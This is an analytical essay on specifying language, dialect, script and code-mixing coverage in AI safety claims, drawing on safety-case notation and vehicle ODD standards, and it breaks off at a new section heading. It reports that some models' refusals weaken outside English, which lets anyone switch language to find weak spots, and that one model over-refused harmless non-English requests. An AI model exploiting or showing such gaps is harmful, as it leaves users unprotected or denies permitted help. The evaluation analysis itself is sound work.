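# Specifying language coverage in an AI safety claim: languages, dialects, scripts and code-mixing

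## What a language coverage claim says

A language coverage claim is the part of a safety claim that specifies which forms of language the safety claim holds for. AI developers and outside testers gather much of their safety evidence by sending a model written requests, each in a particular language, script and style, and judging the replies. If a developer reports only that the model "refuses dangerous requests", or that the testing was "multilingual", outsiders cannot tell whether the result extends to a question in Yoruba, or to one in Hindi typed with Latin letters.

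A language variety is any distinguishable form of a language, from a national standard to the slang of one school. A dialect is a variety that belongs mainly to a region, such as Egyptian Arabic. A register is a variety that goes with a situation, such as formal writing or casual chat. A script is a set of written characters, such as Devanagari or the Latin alphabet. Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages in one conversation, sentence or word. *Language coding* (ISO, 2024) is an international standard for this kind of vocabulary. All of these combine freely. For example, most people filling in a form would list a text message from Cairo as "Arabic" even if it was casual, in Egyptian dialect, written in Latin letters and full of English nouns.

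### Claims, evidence and context

Engineers usually make a safety claim as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the car industry, health care and high-rise building safety have since adopted them. AI companies adopted them late, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think AI companies have borrowed the method loosely, because AI safety cases tend to argue from tests on a finished model, while other industries argue from engineering decisions across the system's whole life.

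A language coverage claim belongs in the last part of the definition, the stated conditions. Nobody in that dispute objects to this part, and the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Safety cases at AISI*, likewise ties the argument to "a particular training or deployment context".

Goal Structuring Notation, a method of diagramming safety arguments developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, gives the conditions on a claim their own symbol. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, a circle holds a reference to evidence, and a solid-headed arrow runs from the claim to whatever supports it. A hollow-headed arrow links the claim to a context element, which defines or limits the claim's scope. The standard's worked example is a factory press that is "acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant",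 with context elements for the press's design, its operation and the plant. If the press is moved to another plant, the argument no longer applies, even if nothing is wrong with the new plant.

Context attached to a claim also applies to every smaller claim and piece of evidence beneath it, and none of these may contradict it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that blanket terms such as "software" can leave part of a claim unsupported. An author might make a top-level claim about software but support it only with evidence about application software, leaving the operating system without support. Similarly, if a top-level claim covers "Arabic" but the tests use only formal Modern Standard Arabic, the claim has no support for Arabic dialects.

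Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous requests, because it refused 1,980 of 2,000 test requests. Company staff wrote all 2,000 in formal English, using complete sentences and standard spelling. The claim should therefore be "the model refuses dangerous requests made in formal written English". The refusal rate is still 99%, but it applies to far fewer people. It doesn't cover someone who writes Nigerian Pidgin, or a teenager in Ohio who types in lowercase slang with no punctuation. Even "in English" would be too broad, because the teenager is writing English too. The model may well refuse dangerous requests from both of them, but the developer has no evidence either way.

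Even readers of two standard forms of English can understand the same safety requirement differently. The notation's standard gives the example of a requirement that a warning light "shall flash momentarily", which an American may read as "in a moment" and a British reader as "for a moment".

When a claim goes beyond its evidence, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises looking for more evidence and, if there is none, narrowing the claim. The developer should then check every larger claim that relied on the old wording. If the lowest claim is narrowed to formal written English, the developer must also narrow a top-level claim such as "safe for public release in forty countries" or find other support for it. A claim can also be too narrow. The group's standard calls a claim like "some hazards have been identified" true but largely uninteresting, and "the model refuses these 2,000 requests"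 would be in the same class. A useful coverage claim extends some way beyond the exact test items to other requests of the same kind, and the author has to say what "the same kind" means.

### Designed for, tested in, written by users

A claim that a system "works in Arabic" can refer to three different sets of varieties: those the developer designed the system for, those somebody tested it in, and those its users write. These sets will seldom match, because testing each variety costs money and users write however they please. Standards for automated vehicles have formal terms for sets like these, including the operational design domain, which means the conditions that a system's makers designed it for.

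Suppose a developer lists Swahili as a supported language and trains the model on plenty of Swahili text, but never runs a safety test in it. A bank in Nairobi that reads the list may reasonably take "supported" to include "safe", but the developer has no Swahili safety results to support that reading.

People worry most about the gap between testing and use. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) calls the general problem a "threat-model coverage gap", meaning a difference between the population a safety test covers and the population that uses the system. Its best parallel is the pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through a fingertip. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients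 as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it was based on, and hospitals had relied on it for decades.

The comparison is a good one, but the language case is worse because anyone can change language, while a patient can't change skin colour to get a different reading. People who never normally write in an untested variety can still use it, with a free translation tool if necessary, including people looking for a weak spot.

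Most of the evidence is in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites an earlier review in which Yong and colleagues examined nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research. Gaikwad argues that every benchmark (a standard set of test items) should declare which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and does not represent, because nobody can judge whether an exclusion matters if it was never declared.

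People may also use a model in languages it was not designed for. Even if a developer says its model is for English only, people will write to it in Farsi because it answers. Leaving Farsi out of the coverage claim is honest, but it does not help these users unless the developer also blocks requests in Farsi or displays a warning.

A less obvious mismatch occurs when testers cover language that hardly any user writes. Non-English test sets often begin as translations from English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report on a joint exercise by government AI institutes in ten languages. They note that English names left in a translated prompt make it accidentally code-mixed, and they prefer that writers adapt each prompt to its own language and culture. A tester who skips that step can claim to cover Telugu based on translated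 text that differs from anything a person in Hyderabad would type.

What users write is the hardest of the three sets for an outsider to find out, because the record is in the service operator's logs. It also changes over time. A system that launches with mostly English-speaking users can gain many Indonesian users by the next quarter, and the old test results will not show the change.

### Answering in a language and being safe in it

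Modern language models pick up many languages from their training data, including some the developer never intended to offer. One of the two models in the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe officially lists only English, yet it could work in other languages. This ability does not show that the model's safety behaviour extends to those languages, though it is easy to assume so.

Tests of language ability and tests of safety measure different things. An ability test measures how well the model does what the user wants, but when the user wants something harmful, doing it well is a safety failure. A model that understands a dangerous request perfectly in Bengali but has never learned to decline it in Bengali is more dangerous than one that can't understand the request.

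A model can even appear safe in a language because it writes that language badly. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a set of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, from Amharic to isiZulu, around scenarios from the countries concerned. The models they tested often gave no harmful help in reply to unsafe prompts, often because the replies were too badly written to help anybody. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance. A tester who counts only harmful answers would record it as a success.

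Gaikwad ran into the same problem on a small scale. He tested an open model on 100 items in English and five other languages, then dropped the 25 about copyright because the model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

If a model gives few harmful answers in Yoruba or Wolof because it writes those languages poorly, a later version that writes them better could lose that protection, even if the safety training hasn't changed. So a coverage claim based on a low rate of harmful answers also needs evidence that the model can give useful answers in the same language variety, at least to harmless requests.

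### Untested and unsafe

Language coverage matters because models' safety behaviour is not the same in every language. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) compared models' scores on English prompts with their scores on a mix of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts. Of the twelve models judged on their own behaviour, seven scored as less safe on the mix. The largest fall was from 0.65 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 means that the model refused every request and 0 means that it complied with every one. Because the mix includes the English prompts, the difference between English and the other three languages is somewhat bigger than that.

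However, two of the twelve models' scores didn't change on the mix, and three rose slightly, so a missing test result can't be treated as a bad one. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) reports an even clearer difference between two models tested in eleven languages besides English. Outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones. Both models are small and old by now, and their exact rates hardly matter, but someone who had guessed "less safe outside English" for both would have been wrong about the second model's problem.

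Inferring a model's safety in one language from its results in a neighbouring language is also risky. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts that native speakers had translated into each of twelve South Asian languages. The replies to a prompt received the same safety label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. That sounds worse than it is, because all twelve have to agree. If each language independently produced a prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all twelve would agree on only about one prompt in eight. Some of the remaining disagreement would probably also appear between two runs in the same language. Still, good results in Hindi don't justify ignoring a miss rate of about one in six.

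In Goal Structuring Notation, a small hollow diamond under a claim shows that the author has deliberately left the claim undeveloped. It doesn't indicate whether the claim is true. A coverage claim should treat an untested language variety the same way. Reading the blank as "safe" is the more common mistake, and a vague word like "multilingual" makes it more likely. Reading it as "unsafe" can also do harm, because a cautious deployer may then deny speakers of smaller languages a service that would have worked well for them. It can be sensible for a deployer to restrict the system where evidence is missing, but the coverage claim should make clear that the restriction reflects missing evidence rather than evidence of harm.

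### Input and output language

"Covers Thai" is still ambiguous because it could refer to the input language, in which the user writes, or the output language, in which the model replies. The two often differ. Someone may write in English and ask for a leaflet in Somali, or paste in a Korean contract and ask about it in French. Sometimes the model switches languages without being asked, and Vij and colleagues saw mixed-language replies in most of the languages they tested. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) includes *RefusEU*, a set of safety tests for twelve languages, which measures how often the reply is in the right language separately from harmfulness.

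The distinction affects how useful a refusal is to the person who receives it. If someone who reads no English writes in Telugu and gets a refusal in English, the tally counts it as a refusal, but that person can't read any explanation or safer alternative it contains. The distinction also affects which part of the system the evidence is about. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, two further models got perfect scores in all four languages because the provider's moderation filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Those scores are good evidence about how the filter handles input in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. They don't show what either model would have written in any of those languages, or what would happen if the filter let through an English request for an answer in Japanese.

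## How AI developers and testers state language coverage

AI companies publish much of their safety evidence in system cards or model cards, which are documents released with a new model that describe how the company tested it. Recent cards list the languages used for a few of the tests, but for many tests they give only a vague phrase or don't mention languages at all.

### Seven named languages

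Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, lists the seven languages in which Anthropic tested single harmful requests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests covered 16 policy areas. The model alone avoided helping with the harm in 94.67% of its replies. The share was 99.53% on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) adds safety guidance.

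A list of language names is useful mainly for showing which languages a test left out, such as Spanish and Bengali in this one. It is less useful to someone whose language is on the list, because Anthropic doesn't state which kind of Arabic it used, or whether the Hindi was in Devanagari or Latin letters. "Mandarin" is more exact than "Chinese" for speech, but it doesn't show whether the written prompts used simplified or traditional characters. The description of the test doesn't mention code-mixing either. Two-letter language codes would have left the same gaps, because "ar" covers every kind of Arabic. More detailed standard codes and tags could have specified dialect and script, since they can distinguish Egyptian from Moroccan Arabic, and Hindi in Latin letters from Hindi in Devanagari.

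The table below gives the languages that Anthropic states for some of the other tests in the same card, with the model's score when it had no system prompt. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Languages stated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single message | Seven, all named | 94.67% |
| Child safety, single message | "All tested languages" | 99.90% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | "All tested languages" | 99.30% |
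| Election integrity, single message | None | 99.67% |
| Child safety, long conversation | None | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversation | None | 60% |
| Election integrity, long conversation | None | 90% |
| Political even-handedness | None | 98.3% |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 42, a few named | 94.0% |
| Indian languages and culture (MILU) | 11, all named | 93.0% |

"All tested languages" presumably means the same seven. The bigger problem is in the long conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user who pursues some aim over many messages. These are the safety tests in the table that the model fails most often, and they have no stated language. Suppose a charity wants to run a counselling service in Hindi. It would care far more about the 60% than about the 99.30%, and it can't tell whether any of those conversations took place in Hindi. (The 60% has a margin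 of error of 14 points, and it rises to 94% with the Claude.ai system prompt.)

### What one score for seven languages can hide

Anthropic reports a single figure for the seven languages together, which could hide large differences between them. For the model alone, 5.33% of all replies were harmful. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, which Anthropic does not state, and every harmful reply came from one language, then about 37% of the replies in that language would be harmful and the other six languages would have none.

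That is the worst case, and the real spread is almost certainly smaller. The same calculation gives a much lower maximum for Claude.ai, where only 0.47% of replies were harmful. Even if all the harmful replies came from one language, its failure rate could not exceed about 3.3%. A very high pooled score over a few languages therefore limits how poorly any one of them could have scored.

The failure rate in one language can be no higher than the pooled failure rate divided by that language's share of the prompts. If only 2% of the prompts were in Hindi, the ceiling for Hindi on Claude.ai would be 23.5% instead of 3.3%. A developer that doesn't want to publish separate results for each language could still publish the number of prompts in each, and readers could calculate the maximum failure rate for each.

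One pooled score in the card shows the result for each language without such a calculation. Anthropic also measured how often the model refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the same seven languages. Without a system prompt, the average refusal rate was 0%, so the rate in every language was also zero, allowing for rounding.

There is good reason to expect results on harmful requests to vary somewhat by language. *MPO* (2025), a paper on training models to be safe in more languages, compares three small open models in six languages. The researchers machine-translated 100 English safety questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and measured how strongly each model favoured the better answer. This preference was significantly weaker in languages with less training text, and it correlated to some extent with how often the models gave harmful replies. Those models are much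 weaker than Claude Fable 5.1, and machine translation may account for part of the difference between languages, but a score pooled across languages would have hidden that difference.

Anthropic could probably publish the split without much work. It already sorts the results by subject, and attributes most of the gap between this model and Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, to requests about illegal drugs.

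### Longer lists for ability than for safety

The last two rows of the table are ability tests, and they cover many more languages than the safety tests do. Global MMLU is a set of exam questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. For at least 35 of them, Anthropic measured what the model knows but names no safety test. MILU covers English and ten languages of India, but only English and Hindi are on the safety list. The other nine, including Bengali and Telugu, have hundreds of millions of speakers in total.

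Since ability in a language doesn't imply safety in it, the languages with good ability scores and no safety scores are the ones to test next.

The ability scores are also averages, and an average over 42 languages gives less information about each language than an average over seven. Global MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. One language could score 25% while the other 41 averaged 95.7%, and the overall score would still be 94.0%. This is unlikely for such a strong model, but the published score doesn't rule it out. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic acknowledges that "output quality varies by language" but doesn't say which languages are worse or by how much. That statement is in the card's introductory section. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,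 found no meaningful differences in that section.

Developers sometimes report ability scores where a reader would expect safety scores. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models built for safety, which judge whether a message breaks a written content policy supplied by a company. Its section on multilingual performance uses a general-knowledge test in 14 languages. The results are reasonable evidence that the models can read those languages, but not that they apply a policy equally well in each, since a classifier could pass an exam in Korean and still miss a threat in Korean slang.

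### Tests that name no language

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's main safety tests without mentioning language. OpenAI built these tests, called Production Benchmarks, from conversations representing difficult cases in its own services, and focused on cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. The card also names no language when it describes the tests for users under 18, for requests with images, and for attempts to get around the model's safety training.

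Researchers in language technology have a norm, often called the Bender rule after the linguist Emily Bender, that they should always name the language they are working on, even if it is English. The rule explicitly includes English because people tend to leave the language out when it is English, as if results in English were results about language in general.

When a research paper doesn't name the languages it tested, the tests were usually in English. The omission is harder to interpret when a company builds a test from its own users' conversations. People write to OpenAI's services in many languages, so an unfiltered sample would contain dozens of them, along with the slang and mixed-language messages that test writers seldom think of. Such a sample might be the best multilingual safety test anyone has. But OpenAI may have kept only the English conversations, perhaps because its graders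 work best in English. OpenAI's description is consistent with either possibility.

Even an unfiltered sample would contain few conversations in languages with few users. A language with one user in a thousand would supply about one conversation in a thousand. Choosing the cases that earlier models handled badly would change these proportions, and an outsider couldn't guess in which direction.

OpenAI is careful about other limits on its results. It warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, because it deliberately chose hard cases. It reports separate results for users under 18 in six categories. In one robustness test, it took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of training, to check whether the protection extends to unfamiliar attacks. Naming the languages it tested would be a first step toward showing whether the protection also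 extends to unfamiliar languages.

### "Multiple languages" and "over 140 languages"

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for an older model, lists "Multilingual Safety" and describes it as an automated evaluation "across multiple languages". This means that the test included at least two languages, at least one of which was probably not English.

The score is just as hard to use, because Google gives only the change from the previous model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. That change is less than 0.2 percentage points, which shows that the new model is about as safe as the old one on this test. If the old model was much less safe in Urdu than in English, the new one may well be too. Software graded the replies, and if it handles Urdu poorly, it could miss the same harmful replies in both models.

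A developer can also state how many languages a model supports. In *Gemma 4 31B*, the card for an open model that anyone can download and run, Google DeepMind claims that the Gemma 4 family has "multilingual support in over 140 languages". This is a claim about ability, and a Wolof speaker cannot tell from the count alone whether Wolof is included. The count also depends on what the developer treats as a separate language. Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian could be counted as one language or three, and the spoken forms of Arabic as one or a couple of dozen, so two developers could claim 140 and 120 languages for the same abilities.

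"Support" is also vague, and it doesn't imply that the model was tested for safety in the language. It could mean that the training data contained some text in the language, that the model scored above some threshold on a test, or that the company will act on complaints from people who use the language.

### What an EU form asks

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, which includes a field for the data's "linguistic characteristics". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* states that the data is in many languages, with good coverage of English, "substantial representation across EU official languages", and some "other languages from around the world".

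Naming a group of languages can work quite well if the group has a fixed membership. The EU's 24 official languages are such a group, and anyone can look them up. However, the word "across" in OpenAI's answer is ambiguous. It could mean that each of the 24 languages has substantial representation, including Maltese and Irish, or that the group as a whole does, mostly because of German, French and Spanish. "Other languages from around the world" has no fixed membership, so no reader could show the claim to be wrong.

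The field also covers only training data, so a regulator could not learn from even a perfect answer whether GPT-6 Astra refuses dangerous requests in Maltese. But OpenAI did write something about language because of the form, and a similar field for safety tests would be easy to add.

### Putting other languages out of scope

Some developers list the supported languages and also declare use in any other language out of scope. Suppose a model card does this with eight languages, including English and Hindi. As a condition of use, the declaration means that a company building on the model should not rely on the developer's testing for an unlisted language such as Tamil, and is responsible for doing its own. This is better than not mentioning other languages, because then each side can assume that the other has tested them.

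If a model card excludes Tamil, that doesn't mean the model is unsafe in Tamil or will refuse to answer in it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can enforce the exclusion by blocking requests in Tamil, but if it releases the model for download, the exclusion works only if people read the card and follow it.

The word "supported" also does not establish that the developer tested safety in all eight listed languages. The developer would have to state separately which safety tests it ran in each language and what the results were.

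A bare list of language names also leaves the boundary of coverage unclear. A user in Delhi might write a question in Hindi with Latin letters and put half of the nouns in English. The message could be in scope because the developer listed both languages, or out of scope because the developer never mentioned mixing them or writing Hindi in Latin script.

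## Rules for stating scope in the vehicle standards

Makers of automated vehicles faced the problem of scope before AI developers did. A car that drives well on a dry motorway may be dangerous on a snowy lane, so makers describe a vehicle's limits with an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions they designed it to operate in. These conditions include road type, weather, time of day and traffic. The ODD of a slow urban shuttle might be fixed routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists, while that of a motorway system might be four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

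ODDs matter mainly for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 of the industry's automation scale, because these vehicles drive themselves only within limits. A Level 5 vehicle can drive anywhere, so its ODD is unlimited. An AI safety claim that mentions no language resembles a Level 5 claim because it sets no language limits, but no developer has tested a model in every language.

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out a taxonomy, or tree of categories, for describing an ODD. BSI, Britain's national standards body, published it as PAS 1883:2020. The three main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. Each divides into attributes and subattributes. Weather, for example, includes wind, rainfall and snowfall. The taxonomy did not set a format for writing the definition itself. ISO (2023) built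 on it in ISO 34503, an international standard with both a taxonomy and a definition format. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) then replaced the 2020 text and serves as a guide to the ISO standard. In April 2025 ASAM (2025), an association of car makers and their suppliers, released OpenODD 1.0.0, which adds formats for exchanging ODDs between programs, including YAML files and spreadsheets.

Engineers have also begun to use ODDs away from roads. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, adapted the idea to farm machinery. They had to describe the work as well as the driving, because a machine's speed and path depend on its job in the field. Language would need bigger changes, but most of the rules are about how to state a boundary, so they would make sense for other kinds of boundary too. ISO 34503 mentions language once, in allowing an ODD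 to classify road signs by the language of their text. The maker of a car that can read only German signs could state that limit in the car's ODD.

### Naming a category includes everything in it

Whoever writes an ODD can choose how much detail to give. But under the inclusion rule in clause 7.1 of ISO 34503, anyone who names a broad category must ensure that all its predefined subcategories are within the ODD, even if the definition doesn't mention them. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that can handle only light rain, meaning less than 2.5 mm per hour. If its maker writes just "rainfall", the ODD also includes heavy rain and cloudbursts, which in Khastgir's suggested bands means more than 100 mm per hour. The maker should write "light rain" and give the limit.

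Under the same rule, a claim to cover "Portuguese" would include the Portuguese of Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique, and a claim to cover "Arabic" would include every spoken form of Arabic on the list the developer uses. A developer that tested only formal Brazilian Portuguese would have to say so. At present, a developer can use a vague word and later say it meant something narrower, but the inclusion rule would make the broad reading the official one.

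The rule depends on the word "predefined". It works for rain because the taxonomy lists the kinds of rain, but "all of Portuguese" has no fixed contents until the author cites a list of its varieties. The author should also state the list's edition, since lists change.

ISO treats places similarly. If an author names a zone as part of the ODD, everything inside it is included unless the author explicitly excludes it. A maker that names a fenced industrial site without exclusions is therefore responsible for every junction and slope inside the fence. AI companies also define scope by place when they announce that a service is available in a country. Under the zone rule, a safety claim covering "users in Nigeria" would include Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and several hundred smaller languages. Few developers would accept that scope, and most would list exclusions, as the rule intends.

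### Measuring each attribute

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute. For rain, Khastgir asks for the intensity in millimetres per hour, and the period and area over which it was measured. The period and area matter because rain varies so much that a car can be in a downpour while the average for the surrounding few kilometres is low.

Some features of language can meet this standard. Software can identify the script of a message from its character codes. Code-mixing can also be measured, for example as the percentage of words from each language, but averages are a problem here too, because a conversation that is 10% English overall may contain one message entirely in English. The author would need to state whether the percentage applies to a sentence, a message or a whole conversation.

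Dialects are much harder to specify than rain, which can be measured in standard units, and this is the main limit on borrowing from the vehicle standards. No instrument can measure how Egyptian an Arabic sentence is. Many short sentences would look the same in Cairo and Amman, and two native speakers may disagree about the dialect of a longer one.

Khastgir considered snowfall rates too difficult to measure meaningfully, and based the snow classes on how far a person can see: more than 1 km in light snow, between 0.5 and 1 km in moderate snow, and less than 0.5 km in heavy snow. A developer could likewise rely on people's judgement by having three native speakers from Cairo label each test prompt separately and reporting how often they agreed. This is weaker than the rule for snow, because visibility is still measured in kilometres.

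Every situation must also fall either inside or outside the ODD, according to the ASAM concept paper that preceded OpenODD. A dialect claim can meet that requirement only if its author picks a cut-off, for instance that a prompt counts as Egyptian when two of the three speakers label it so. The cut-off is arbitrary, but readers can see it and object to it.

### New categories and local names

No taxonomy lists everything, so ISO lets authors add attributes where the existing ones do not describe their conditions well enough. They must justify each addition, put it in the right place in the tree, and avoid conflicts with what is already there. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, a draft of the 2025 guide, includes such additions for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

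Where a developer places a language variety in the tree can change what other developers' claims cover. Suppose a developer with many users in Nairobi wants to add Sheng, a youth slang built largely from Swahili and English. It could put Sheng under Swahili or treat it as a mixture of two languages. If it puts Sheng under Swahili, the inclusion rule means that anyone who uses this taxonomy and claims "Swahili" also claims Sheng, whether or not they tested it. Other developers would have good reason to ask it to justify that choice.

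A different problem is that names for the same type of road vary by country. The taxonomy's "radial roads" are "A-roads" in Britain, for example. ISO requires authors who use local names to define them, so that readers can match them to the standard categories. Test reports also need to define popular names for language varieties, because readers may not be able to tell from the name alone what was tested. "Hinglish" can mean Hindi with many English words in it, Hindi typed in Latin letters, or both at once, and some people use it for Indian English. "Darija" usually means Moroccan Arabic, but Algerians use almost the same word for their own dialect.

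### Conditions that a checklist misses

Some limits apply only in combination. ISO describes a vehicle with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain, and requires authors to state such relationships between attributes. A checklist, the natural format for an ODD, is poorly suited to showing these relationships.

In an annex to PAS 1883:2020, Khastgir presents one imaginary ODD twice, first as a checklist and then in sentences. The checklist has a "Yes" next to motorways and no row for weather. The sentences also permit motorways, except in rainfall. Someone who read only the checklist would send the vehicle onto a wet motorway. An extra row for rain wouldn't solve this. The vehicle is allowed on motorways and in rain, so both rows would have a "Yes", and the reader still wouldn't know that the combination is prohibited.

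The same thing can happen with language and script:

| Attribute | Value | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Yes |
| Language | Hindi | Yes |
| Script | Latin | Yes |
| Script | Devanagari | Yes |

If the developer tested English in Latin letters and Hindi in Devanagari, all four answers are true, but a reader would still reasonably conclude that the claim covers Hindi in Latin letters, which nobody tested. Adding the sentence "Hindi is covered only in Devanagari" prevents this mistake. Such exceptions can also be machine-readable. In one notation that ASAM considered for OpenODD, the motorway limit is "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain", and "SUITABLE Hindi EXCEPT WHEN Latin script" would work the same way.

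A table can also record the exception if it has a row for every combination, but such tables grow quickly. Two options each for language, dialect, script, register and mixing require 32 rows, compared with ten in a checklist. Sentences are shorter than such a table when there are few exceptions.

A condition can also change what the system does. The car in ISO's example slows down in the rain instead of stopping. Similarly, a medical chatbot might answer questions about doses in English but pass the same questions to a nurse if they are in Somali.

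### What happens to languages nobody listed

A definition needs a default for anything it doesn't mention. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of definition. A restrictive definition, such as "English and Hindi", includes only what it lists. A permissive definition, such as "all languages except Tamil", includes everything it doesn't exclude. Skoglund and colleagues expressed the ISO taxonomy in the computer language Pkl and chose a restrictive definition.

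ASAM recommends restrictive definitions as the overall default. Its concept paper quotes a British project, MUSICC, which argues that the real world contains conditions that no taxonomy lists. A restrictive definition clearly excludes these conditions, since nobody can design a vehicle for a condition they did not foresee. Under a permissive definition, their status is unclear.

A permissive definition can also grow without anyone editing it. In ASAM's example, somebody adds cloudbursts to a list of rain types. Any permissive ODD that uses the list and doesn't exclude cloudbursts then includes them, even though the car hasn't changed. Restrictive ODDs stay the same. Similarly, if a developer claimed "all languages except Tamil", each language added to its list would extend the safety claim without any new tests.

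The restrictive default is therefore better for language, dialect and script. Safety evidence exists only where somebody has gathered it, so any language not named in a claim should be outside its scope.

Nobody can list everything about how people write, and a claim that was restrictive in every respect would exclude a large share of real messages if it failed to mention typing errors and emoji. Felske and colleagues explain that OpenODD allows the restrictive or permissive mode to be set for the whole definition or for individual attributes. A language claim could therefore be restrictive about languages, dialects and scripts and permissive about typing errors and emoji, provided that the test prompts contained a normal amount of both.

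To claim only what they tested, authors need a restrictive list with narrow terms. "English and Hindi" excludes Tamil, but the inclusion rule still applies within each listed language, so the claim covers Scottish, Singaporean and Nigerian English.

### Design, target and current domains

Alongside the ODD, ISO defines a target operational domain and a current operational domain. All three have close equivalents for a language model:

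| Domain | For a vehicle | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Conditions its makers designed it for | Varieties its developer designed it for |
| Target operational domain | Conditions where its operator will use it | Varieties its expected users write |
| Current operational domain | Conditions around it at this moment | Variety of the message it has just received |

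Clause 5 of ISO 34503 is inconsistent about whether the target domain contains the design domain or the reverse. ISO first states that the target domain will often be a superset of the design domain, then that the design domain is generally the superset, and then that either one may contain the other. The draft from ISO (2022) has only one such sentence, in which the superset is the general operational domain, or whatever conditions the real world may present. The editors probably changed that term and added the other sentences later without reconciling them.

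The first two statements are compatible if one describes what happens and the other sets a requirement. Vehicles usually encounter conditions their makers didn't plan for, but they should be designed for everything in the place where they will work. Likewise, a company that buys a language model is entitled to ask for one that covers all of its users.

Often neither the target domain nor the design domain contains the other. In ASAM's example, an imaginary city has cyclists, fog, snow and dense traffic but no lorries, and an imaginary vehicle can cope with lorries but with none of the other four. ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself there. Suppose that a clinic's patients write in English, Arabic and Somali, and that a developer designed its model for English, Arabic and French. The model covers as many languages as the clinic needs, but it includes French instead of Somali.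 Where the target domain goes beyond the design domain, ISO requires measures to reduce the risk, which for the clinic could be a human interpreter.

The clinic can find this gap only if it has listed its patients' languages. ISO expects buyers to do this kind of work, and gives the example of a city council that writes its own ODD definition as part of the specification for a transport service.

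While running, an automated vehicle has to compare its current domain, meaning the conditions around it, with its ODD. ISO also calls for it to predict when it is about to leave the ODD, early enough to hand over to a person, continue in a reduced mode or bring itself to a safe stop. A chatbot can check the language of each message, but it gets no warning of a change, because a user can switch from English to Tagalog in the middle of a sentence. However, unlike a car moving at 70 km/h, a chatbot can pause before it replies.

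### Testing inside, across and outside the boundary

Once the boundary of the ODD is clear, ISO recommends testing on both sides of it. Tests should cover whether the vehicle operates correctly inside the ODD, what happens when it crosses the boundary, and how it responds outside, for example whether it rejects an attempt to switch on automated driving. The outside tests are meant to prevent people from using the vehicle in conditions it wasn't designed for.

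Suppose a developer declares coverage of English and of Hindi in Devanagari, and promises to block everything else. The inside tests are requests in those two forms. For the crossing tests, a tester could start a conversation in Hindi and drift into Marathi, a different language that also uses Devanagari, or stay in Hindi but switch to Latin letters. The outside tests would be in Marathi or Tamil from the first message. If the model answers a harmless Marathi question in fluent Marathi, it fails the outside test, however good the answer is, because the developer promised to block Marathi.

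If the developer promised only a warning, the tester checks for the warning. If the developer promised nothing about other languages, the tester has nothing to check outside the boundary.

ISO also requires a comparison of the tests with the ODD to find out how much of it they cover. For a language claim, this can be as simple as a list of the declared varieties with the number of test prompts in each. A zero means that the claim goes beyond the evidence for that variety, while prompts in an undeclared variety suggest that the developer might be able to claim more. Outsiders can make the comparison only if the developer publishes both the list and the numbers. Anthropic published only the list for its seven-language test.

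The comparison doesn't show how many prompts are enough. Either one prompt or 500 would raise the Hindi count above zero, and ISO 34503 doesn't cover the basic test procedures for its attributes.

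## What ISO 639 codes and language tags identify

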